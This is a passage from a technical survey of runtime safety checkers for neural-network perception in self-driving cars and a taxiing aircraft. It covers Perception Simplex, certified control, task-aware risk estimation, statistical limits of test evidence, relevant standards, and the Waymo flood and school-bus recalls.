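where a and b depend on the lidar and its position on the car. Every obstacle above this limit is detectable, provided that the beams return normally, the obstacle is wide enough and at least one beam hits the road in front of it. For the lidar used in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recorded drives, the required width at 75 metres is 17 centimetres. The required height is below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres. A person lying on the road may be lower than that, so the guarantee would cover them only at a shorter distance.

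The detection distance determines how fast the car may drive. If the car can brake at a, the computer needs a time L to respond, and D is the distance available for stopping, the highest safe speed is

v = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L

In the simulated tests, the obstacle was 0.75 metres high, about the height of a saloon car's rear. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a response time of 0.01 seconds, the speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. The gaps between the lidar's 32 beams set the limit, so more beams would allow a higher speed.

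The table applies the formula to other conditions.

| Condition | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 64 km/h |
| Response time of 0.048 s, the sum of the slowest times measured for the checker's parts | 63 km/h |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 47 km/h |
| Haze that reduces the lidar's range to 10 m | 44 km/h |
| Gentle braking at 3 m/s² | 40 km/h |

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A cyclist crossing the road may still be detected in time, but the proof does not cover that case.

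#### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues first ran the lidar algorithm on 16 scenes from the Waymo dataset. These scenes contained 7,565 labelled objects that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them, attributing 153 to oversized or misplaced labels and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes.

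This is good evidence that the algorithm works in clear weather, the only weather in the sample. However, the same vehicle appears in many successive frames, so the objects were not all different. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves.

They then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second, from 10 to 100 metres away, and removed the vehicle from the network's object list. Below 17.71 metres per second, the results were the same as for a car that braked as soon as the simulation began. Above that speed, the car collided more often than one that braked immediately.

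The checker only tests whether the network has detected an obstacle, not whether the car responds sensibly. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the network detects the deer, the checker releases the brake even if the car then hits it, because the checker can't judge whether swerving would cause a worse crash. By the same rule, the checker would probably not have braked in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software had the woman on its object list for more than five seconds but predicted her path wrongly.

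### What the checker's caution costs

A checker that uses only obstacle positions may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured this unnecessary braking in the CARLA driving simulator. The main driving software was TransFuser++, a learned system that processes camera and lidar data in a single network. To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

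With an obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs when it used the network alone, but stopped safely every time with the checker. With an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car finished all ten runs without a collision when it used the network alone. With the checker, it finished one run and braked to a halt in the other nine.

The new design reduces this problem by letting the checker use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The checker brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther away. The car then finished seven of the ten runs. It took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone, partly because the network drove too fast for the checker to guarantee a stop.

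Safety standards normally forbid verified components from relying on unverified ones. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane estimates are an acceptable exception because the network does not use lane estimates to detect obstacles or obstacle detections to estimate lanes. Wrong lane estimates also make a car unsafe whether or not it has the checker. The original guarantee therefore still holds if only obstacle detection fails.

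The risk is that both estimates are wrong at once. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the checker. If both errors are present, the probability of an accident is

without a checker: f₁ + f₂ − f₁·f₂

with the original checker: f₁

with the new checker: f₁ + f₂·f₃ − f₁·f₂·f₃

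The added risk depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as marginal. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three probabilities are 91%, 10% and about 51%. Joint errors are also plausible because one network produces both estimates from the same images. If glare hides a lane marking and a parked car, the checker could place the car in the wrong lane and only release the accelerator.

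### Certified control

Chow and colleagues argue that a conventional checker can't be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and also prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. For example, a simple checker that brakes when 10% of the lidar points are close will brake for snowflakes, but if it waits for 90%, it will miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from a motorcycle requires more complex software, which is harder to verify.

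They apply the same test to two safety layers in commercial use. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of rules for keeping a safe distance and giving way, can cover many more situations, but it relies on the car's full perception system, so it cannot protect a pedestrian that system misses.

Engineers can verify Perception Simplex, and it prevents collisions with stationary obstacles in clear air below a certain speed. However, it stopped the car unnecessarily in nine out of ten runs.

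Certified control requires the main controller, a learned system, to supply a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate is a selection of sensor readings that shows the action is safe. Each sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can choose among the readings but can't alter them. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. This works because the controller does the difficult work of producing the certificate, and checking it is often much easier.

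To drive straight ahead, the controller has to give the monitor a certificate made up of lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane and have no large gaps between them. The controller may leave out reflections from snow, but leaving out those from a fallen branch creates a large gap, so the monitor rejects the certificate.

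Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way and rejected them when the controller had wrongly filtered out the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231, even though the controller used no machine learning.

The permitted gap limits what a certificate can prove. In these tests, a certificate ruled out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, roughly the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). At that distance, it would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A horizontal barrier could also fit between two rows of beams. An open road may be even harder to certify, because a beam that hits nothing within the lidar's range produces no point for the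 certificate.

#### Certificates for lane markings

Lane markings are harder to certify than free space, because their meaning is a convention rather than a physical fact. In a second version of the monitor, the controller supplies a camera image and the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and present in the image. On recorded drives with Openpilot, the monitor caught several lane errors, which Openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds. It also rejected a correct line whose paint had faded, and it failed when other cars covered the markings. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a production car.

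A bright reflection on a concrete barrier can pass for a lane line in an image. Chow and colleagues therefore added lidar points to the certificate that the monitor checks, to show that the line lies on the road surface. The monitor then rejected a false line made of tape on a raised platform. It still relied on the main controller's estimate of where the road surface was, so the software producing that estimate became part of the trusted base.

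### The hierarchical monitor

*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) uses learned software inside the checker but restricts what that software can do. The monitor gives each lidar point three scores: one from a fixed rule about the point's height above the road and the slope around it, one from a neural network that estimates which areas contain objects, and one from a network that labels the camera image.

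The monitor keeps any point that the rule scores above 0.9, regardless of the networks' output. It keeps a point scored between 0.5 and 0.9 only if the networks provide enough support, and it discards all other points. The networks therefore can't remove a clear obstacle, though their support can lead the monitor to keep a doubtful point.

The monitor then compares the remaining points with the main detector's object list and corrects the list. Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor with PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on recordings from Lyft. They counted 3,046 objects on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side.

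| PointPillars score threshold | Missed, detector alone | False, detector alone | Missed, with monitor | False, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

All four objects that remained undetected were largely hidden behind other vehicles. On its own, the detector had missed a clearly visible cyclist at a threshold of 0.3. The monitor's false alarms came from overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind a car on a wet road.

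The monitor without PointPillars missed four objects and raised 59 false alarms, almost the same as the combined system at a threshold of 0.5. PointPillars therefore added almost nothing to obstacle detection, though the car still needs it for classes and exact shapes. The fixed rule alone missed 15 objects. Detecting 11 of those depended on the two networks, so a safety argument based only on the rule could not include them.

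These results probably overstate how well the networks trained on the Lyft recordings perform. The test frames made up about 5% of each recorded scene, and the training frames came from the rest of the same scenes, so the networks had been trained on images nearly identical to the test images. This overlap does not affect the fixed rule's result, because the rule involves no training.

### TaxiNet: an aircraft that steers by camera

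Boeing's TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

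This output is easier to check than a list of objects. It always contains the same two numbers, so there are no missed detections, and other instruments can measure the same quantities. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes three monitors that measure them with conventional algorithms. One uses the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's motion, another uses classical computer vision, and the third uses GPS. A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence estimate, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt.

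The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software meets them. The proof can't establish that the chosen monitor is right. If one monitor is wrong but reports high confidence, the selector will choose it over two correct ones, so the quality of the confidence estimates is critical.

Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that the system could stay safe despite defects in the network, based on a demonstration in which Collins Aerospace simulated a defect. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but a test with chosen defects doesn't measure how often the monitors would miss a real error or stop the aircraft needlessly.

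### Choosing a fallback

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a taxiing aircraft, though Collins Aerospace still aimed to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway, where other aircraft may need to land. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies Simplex to an air taxi that lands vertically among homes and workplaces. The air taxi has fewer options, because it can pause its descent but can hover only as long as its battery lasts.

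The proof behind Perception Simplex assumes that a stopped car is safe, which may not be true on a motorway. The proof covers the car hitting an obstacle ahead, but not another vehicle hitting the car from behind.

Steering around the obstacle or pulling over may be safer than braking in a straight line, but both require information about what is beside the car. If perception has just missed one object, there is little reason to trust its output for the next lane. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was pulling over after its software had misjudged where she was. A fallback should therefore require less information than the function it replaces, and braking in a straight line requires the least.

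The checker can also ask the main software for a new plan before it brakes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, it sends the missed obstacle's position to the planner. If the new plan is safe, the car follows it, and otherwise the checker brakes. A separate test in the nuPlan simulator used a planner that, unlike TransFuser++, could accept the added obstacle. With this method, the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. The method worked when the planner changed lanes before the car came so close that the checker had to brake.

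In this method, the checker makes the final decision, so a bad new plan can't make the car less safe with respect to the obstacles the checker covers. However, the checker's proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so a fast motorcycle approaching from behind would not make it reject a lane change.

Chow and colleagues consider handing control to a human problematic too, because people become less vigilant when they supervise automation for a long time.

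Another solution is to drive more slowly from the start. At the detection distance in the *Perception Simplex* simulation, a car that never exceeds 40 km/h can stop with gentle braking, which is much less dangerous for the traffic behind. However, this keeps the car at least a third below the permitted speed, even during the many hours when perception makes no error. That may be acceptable for a shuttle bus in a city centre but not for a car on a motorway.

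### When the trusted sensor is blind

A verified algorithm can still produce wrong results if its sensor data is wrong. Both versions of Perception Simplex rely on lidar, and the 2026 study explicitly assumes that no sensor fails. Fog, smoke and dust break this assumption even when the hardware has no fault.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. Dense fog would cut the simulated lidar's range to 1 metre. Its lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away, so the lidar would no longer detect the road. The proof requires at least one point on the road, so it would not cover any speed. These factors are rough, and the calculation leaves out the false points that droplets produce.

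The system therefore has to measure how far its lidar can currently detect obstacles and reduce the car's speed to match. Bansal and colleagues leave this measurement to other work. If the measurement is wrong, the car may drive too fast while the checker finds no obstacle and raises no alarm.

Certified control responds better to a blind sensor than Perception Simplex, which lets the car continue unless it finds an obstacle. Certified control requires evidence that the road is clear. If smoke blocks the lidar beams, the controller has no points from beyond the stopping distance to put in the certificate, and the monitor does not let the car continue. This requirement also means that a dirty lidar can stop a car on an empty road.

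A checker that shares a sensor with the main detector offers no protection if that sensor fails. In the test of the hierarchical monitor, the checker and the detector used the same lidar points. Buerkle and colleagues recommend using other types of sensor in parallel in a finished vehicle. Radar would be a natural choice in fog, but the detection limits proven for lidar would not apply to it, so engineers would have to derive new ones.

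### Driving without an object list

Some of these networks produce side outputs in addition to driving commands. TransFuser++ reports detected objects and lanes, which the checker in *Synergistic Simplex* uses. But a side output may not reflect what determined the command. A network could report a pedestrian correctly and still steer towards her, and comparing object lists would not reveal the error.

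Checking the proposed action itself is safer. The checker finds the occupied areas with its own sensor, calculates where the command would take the car, and rejects the command if that path crosses an occupied area. Bansal and colleagues prove that such a system always chooses a safe action if its checks are correct and a safe fallback is always available. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to end-to-end networks as well as modular systems.

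How early the checker can act depends on what the network outputs. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. If the network outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds that passes through the vehicle, the checker can reject it at once, and braking at about 2.8 metres per second squared is enough to stop in time. If the network outputs only the current steering and pedal positions, the checker can't determine whether the network is about to brake. It then has to either intervene early, at the risk of a false alarm, or wait until the vehicle is about 16 metres away and brake at 7 metres per second squared. A developer who wants a gentle and effective checker should therefore have the network output a trajectory.

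Certified control is harder to combine with an end-to-end network. Chow and colleagues assume that the main controller can provide evidence that its action is safe, and they consider end-to-end learning dangerous because it may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. A separate program could perhaps gather the lidar points for the network's chosen path, since the monitor's check doesn't depend on which program selected them.

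A system can also monitor the network's internal values, although this caught few errors in the runway tests described earlier. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes a monitor that records which neurons are active for the training data and rejects a decision if it comes with a pattern of active neurons not seen in that data.

A check against occupied space also can't cover every rule of the road. If an end-to-end network drives through a red light at an empty junction, its path is free of obstacles and the lidar checker will accept it. To prevent this, the checker would need the colour of the light, either from a camera and software that interprets its images or from a signal sent by the traffic light.

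## Measuring whether a check prevents harm

A lidar monitor could detect every obstacle in a test and still let a car run a red light. A monitor's score therefore means little until the designer defines which errors are dangerous and how early the monitor must raise an alarm.

### How to score a monitor

Three measures describe a monitor's performance:

share caught = dangerous errors that raise an alarm / all dangerous errors

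false-alarm rate = harmless situations that raise an alarm / all harmless situations

time left = time of the collision − time of the first alarm

Researchers call the share caught recall. They also report precision, the share of alarms that are justified.

The definition of a dangerous error should come from the vehicle's safety objectives. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. An engineer can turn this into a testable requirement by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. The same rule would be too cautious for a car's emergency brake. The brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but may only need to slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser alone can't reliably tell pedestrians from vehicles.

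The time a car needs depends on its speed and how hard it brakes. If it approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, responds after a delay L and brakes at a, the alarm has to come at least

L + v / (2a)

before the car would reach the obstacle at constant speed. The table uses a delay of half a second.

| Speed | Braking at 7 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
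| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.6 s | 5.5 s |

Braking after a later alarm can only soften the impact.

### Why a high score on a dataset can mislead

Most tests of monitors score them frame by frame, but most frames with an error are harmless. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 frames with a missed object. In 990 of them the detector missed a parked car in a side street, and in the other ten it missed a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. A monitor that flags only the 990 frames catches 99% of the errors but never flags the missed pedestrian. Another monitor might flag only the last three frames before impact. It catches the dangerous error, but at ten frames a second it leaves about 0.3 seconds to brake.

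False alarms can also cancel a monitor's benefit. Let D be the number of dangerous errors per hour, r the share caught in time, and s the share of those in which the fallback prevents a crash. If F is the number of false alarms per hour and h the probability that one causes a crash, then

crashes prevented per hour = D·r·s − F·h

Suppose an error that would cause a crash occurs once in 10,000 hours, the monitor catches 90% of these errors in time, and the fallback works in 80% of those cases. The monitor then prevents 0.72 crashes per 10,000 hours. If it also raises one false alarm an hour, and one in 20,000 false alarms causes a crash, it causes 0.5 crashes over the same period. With two false alarms an hour, it would cause more crashes than it prevents. The same could easily be true of a detector of unfamiliar input that stops the car whenever there is fog.

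### Task-aware risk estimation

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a monitor that raises an alarm only if a perception fault endangers the car's planned path. It works in five steps:

1. A fault detector identifies what has failed. For example, the radar detects an obstacle ahead, but the camera misses it and the fusion software discards the radar detection.
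2. A generator produces plausible versions of the true scene. In this case, each contains an obstacle at the position the radar measured. Its class varies because the radar can't identify it.
3. A prediction network samples 1,000 possible futures from the scene the car perceives and 1,000 from the plausible scenes, assuming the car keeps to its plan.
4. The software gives each future a risk cost, based either on the time to collision or on distance adjusted for relative motion.
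5. The monitor raises an alarm if the plausible futures are much riskier than the perceived ones.

The comparison in the last step uses the probability

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the cost in the perceived scene, B is the cost in the plausible scenes, and θ is a cost that most perceived futures stay below. Suppose another car cuts in sharply and the perception module detects it correctly, but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The sharp manoeuvre is equally risky in both scenes, so R stays low and the cyclist causes no alarm.

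The software can't observe how A and B depend on each other, so it calculates a lower limit for R that holds for any dependence:

R ≥ 1 − (F + ε) / p

Here p is the share of perceived futures that should stay below θ, and F is the share of plausible futures that do. Because the number of samples is limited, the method includes a margin ε and sets θ slightly higher. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, ε is 0.039. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds 0.9.

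For p = 0.95, if 4% of the plausible futures stay below θ, the limit is 0.92 and there is an alarm. If 10% do, the limit is 0.85 and there is no alarm. An alarm therefore requires the missed object to make the plan riskier in nearly every future. A pedestrian who steps into the road in only half of them would not trigger one, although most drivers would slow down for her. A designer could add a lower threshold that triggers light braking, since Antonante and colleagues allow for several thresholds with different responses.

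#### The tests

They built 100 scenarios in the nuPlan simulator and injected at least one perception fault into each, such as a missed vehicle, a ghost or a wrong speed. The car crashed in 24 of them. The table shows how three kinds of monitor performed, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The task-aware rows use the distance-based cost.

| Monitor | Crashes with an alarm, of 24 | False alarms, of 76 | Average time from alarm to crash |
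|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aware, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 5.3 s |
| Task-aware, p = 0.95 | 23 | 11 | 5.2 s |
| Task-aware, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 4.7 s |
| Fixed limit on collision probability | 22 | 57 | 4.3 s |
| Worst-case motion | 23 | 71 | 7.1 s |

The worst-case monitor assumes that the car and the other road users all steer towards a collision. It was hardly better than an alarm that is always on, which would have caught all 24 crashes with 76 false alarms. It also gave the longest warning, but an alarm that is almost always on can easily do that.

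The task-aware monitor's main advantage is that it raises few false alarms. At p = 0.99, the median warning time was 3.0 seconds, much shorter than the average. According to the earlier table, that is enough for hard braking at motorway speed but not for gentle braking. The monitor took 0.29 seconds on average to reach a result, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels almost 6 metres. Antonante and colleagues expect a faster prediction network to shorten this delay.

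The setting with the fewest false alarms has no statistical guarantee. With p = 0.99 and a margin of 0.039, the method would need a cost that more than 100% of the sampled futures stay below, which is impossible. About 15,000 samples would reduce the margin enough for the formula to apply.

Precision would also be far lower in traffic than the 81% in this test, because nearly a quarter of the test scenarios ended in a crash, a much larger share than in traffic. If only one perception fault in 1,000 would cause a crash on real roads, and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 66 false alarms and 0.9 justified ones per 1,000 faults. Only about 1.4% of its alarms would be justified.

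Antonante and colleagues left out the hardest part of the problem by assuming a working fault detector and creating the plausible scenes from the true ones, with small errors added (a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for position). The monitor therefore had nearly correct information about the object that perception had missed. In real use, a pedestrian whom every sensor missed would not appear in any plausible scene. If a real fault detector found 67% of faults, as the factor graph did in the Apollo experiments, and the risk estimate caught 92% of the dangerous ones it found, the whole chain would catch about 61% of dangerous faults.

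### Decision rules that tolerate wrong outputs

Perception errors can also be harmless because a decision depends on many outputs. Fränzle and Hein argue in *Safer Than Perception* that a well-chosen decision rule can be wrong much less often than the outputs it combines. Designers should therefore measure errors in the decision as well as in each detection.

In one example, a car checks for a flat obstacle on the road ahead. The software divides the area into 15 cells, and a classifier labels each cell as occupied or empty. It detects an occupied cell 85% of the time and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied 20% of the time. Any relevant obstacle covers exactly six cells. Because perception is imperfect, it matters a great deal whether the rule requires one occupied cell or six. With perfect perception, both rules would give the same result, since the number of occupied cells would be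 either zero or at least six.

| Cells that must be reported as occupied | False alarm on an empty road | One obstacle missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 96.5% | Less than 0.1% |
| At least 3 | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| At least 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| At least 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| At least 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

A rule that requires five cells raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer obstacles than a single classifier. Requiring six cuts false alarms to less than a third of a single cell's rate but misses slightly more obstacles. Fränzle and Hein show how standard optimisation software could find the rule that detects the most real cases while keeping wrong activations below a set limit. They had not yet tested this on a vehicle.

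The method needs reliable knowledge of the obstacle's size. If a real obstacle covered only three cells, the six-cell rule would detect it 34% of the time and would be another filter that discards small obstacles.

The calculation also assumes that errors in different cells are independent, but glare or an unfamiliar object can affect many neighbouring cells together. If glare made all 15 cells appear occupied in 5% of frames, the six-cell rule's false-alarm rate would rise from 6.1% to about 10.8%. Fränzle and Hein expect the benefit to grow with a finer grid. It would if errors stayed independent, but smaller cells lie closer together and are more likely to share an error.

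Combining outputs can also make a decision worse. A car may overtake only if the oncoming lane is clear, so a simple rule would require every cell in that lane to be empty. With 15 cells, each independently misreported as occupied 20% of the time, the car could overtake on an empty road only 3.5% of the time. Tolerating a few occupied cells would let it overtake more often, but the designer must show that a real motorcycle always covers more cells than the rule ignores.

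### What driving without a failure can prove

The most direct evidence that a check prevents harm is a long period of driving without a crash, but this proves less than it may appear to. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

This probability falls to 5% when λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, which is the same 95% upper limit as for joint failures of two channels. With one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n.

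Fränzle and Hein estimate that human drivers travel considerably more than a million kilometres between accidents with injuries. To show that automated cars have at most one such accident per million kilometres, a company must drive them 3 million kilometres without any, or 4.7 million with one. The calculation assumes that the software and the mix of conditions stay the same.

The same rule limits what a company can claim about a monitor, but here n is the number of dangerous errors in the test. If the monitor catches all n errors, its true miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

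| Claimed share caught | Dangerous errors needed, all caught |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |

The nuPlan test had 24 crashes, and the monitor caught 22 of them at its strictest setting. The true share could reasonably be anywhere between 73% and 99%, so 24 crashes are too few to tell which task-aware setting catches the most. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, collecting 300 such errors on the road would take about 3 million hours.

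### What simulation and fault injection add

Fault injection creates perception errors deliberately, so engineers don't have to wait for them to occur. An engineer can remove a pedestrian from the object list in thousands of simulated scenes and measure how often the monitor responds in time. In simulation, unlike on the road, the engineer can also repeat the same scene without the monitor to find out whether the error would have caused a crash.

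These tests measure how often a given error leads to a crash. To estimate the crash rate in traffic, an engineer also needs to know how often each kind of error occurs:

crashes per hour = Σ (rate of error i) × (share of error i that still leads to a crash)

Fault injection measures how often a monitor catches each kind of error, but not how often each kind occurs on the road. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of sudden misses and 60% of slowly growing position errors. In a test with equal numbers of each, it catches about 80% of all errors. If nine in ten dangerous errors on the road are of the slow kind, it catches only about 64% there.

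The injected errors also have to resemble real ones in size, duration, and how often several sensors make them together. Simulated road users need to behave realistically too. In the nuPlan tests, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths even when the car behaved differently than in the recording, so they could not jump aside or hesitate.

Even a very large simulation can't include an error that nobody thought to inject. On Qantas 72, for example, the unforeseen error was a pair of spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Randomly varying the timing and length of injected errors might produce such a combination, but it would not add a kind of error that is missing from the list of errors to inject.

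### What standards ask of monitoring

Standards for automated vehicles and aircraft cover two activities called monitoring. One is an onboard check that can change the vehicle's behavior within a fraction of a second. The other is collecting data from vehicles in service so the manufacturer can tell whether its safety claims still hold.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a missed pedestrian in a clear camera image. Manufacturers following it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, evaluate the remaining risk and monitor for new hazards after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including safety measures during operation.

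UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the argument remain true. The standard does not set a pass mark, so a company has to justify its own target for the share of errors a monitor catches.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes closest to describing a monitor inside the vehicle. It calls for applicants to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for and its outputs stay within specified limits.

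### The Waymo flood recall

A monitor that checks only perception can't prevent a crash when the perception output is right and the response is wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

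Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because, according to the recall filing, a car that detects a flooded lane on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop. NHTSA's summary, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), also describes a vehicle that slows and then drives into standing water.

Comparing the camera with the lidar would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the water. A useful check would have rejected any planned path that entered the flooded area. The word "potentially" suggests that the car could not tell whether the water was too deep to cross. Slowing down is a sensible first response to uncertain evidence, but it helps only if the car then gets better evidence or stops in time. A safer rule would let the car slow at first but require it to stop before the water unless it could establish that the water was shallow enough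 to cross.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These restrictions did not depend on the car's own assessments. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA asked it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

The interim remedy depended on knowing where floods were likely. In May, robotaxis got stuck in Atlanta in flooding that, according to Waymo, began before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a passenger whose car got stuck three times on one journey. The first time, the car's fallback of pulling over for safety took it into a flooded car park. Later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, which could mean it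 had not detected the water, but the published account includes no sensor data.

Waymo suspended service in six cities after that week's storms (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). In November it also paused service in San Francisco, where several robotaxis had blocked traffic because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Stopping for water can thus block traffic, a harm that a test counting only collisions would miss.

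An earlier Waymo recall involved a similar mistake. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software late that year. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The number of violations alone can't show whether it failed, since a growing fleet meets more school buses. Investigators would need to compare the share of encounters with stopped buses that ended in a violation before and after the update.
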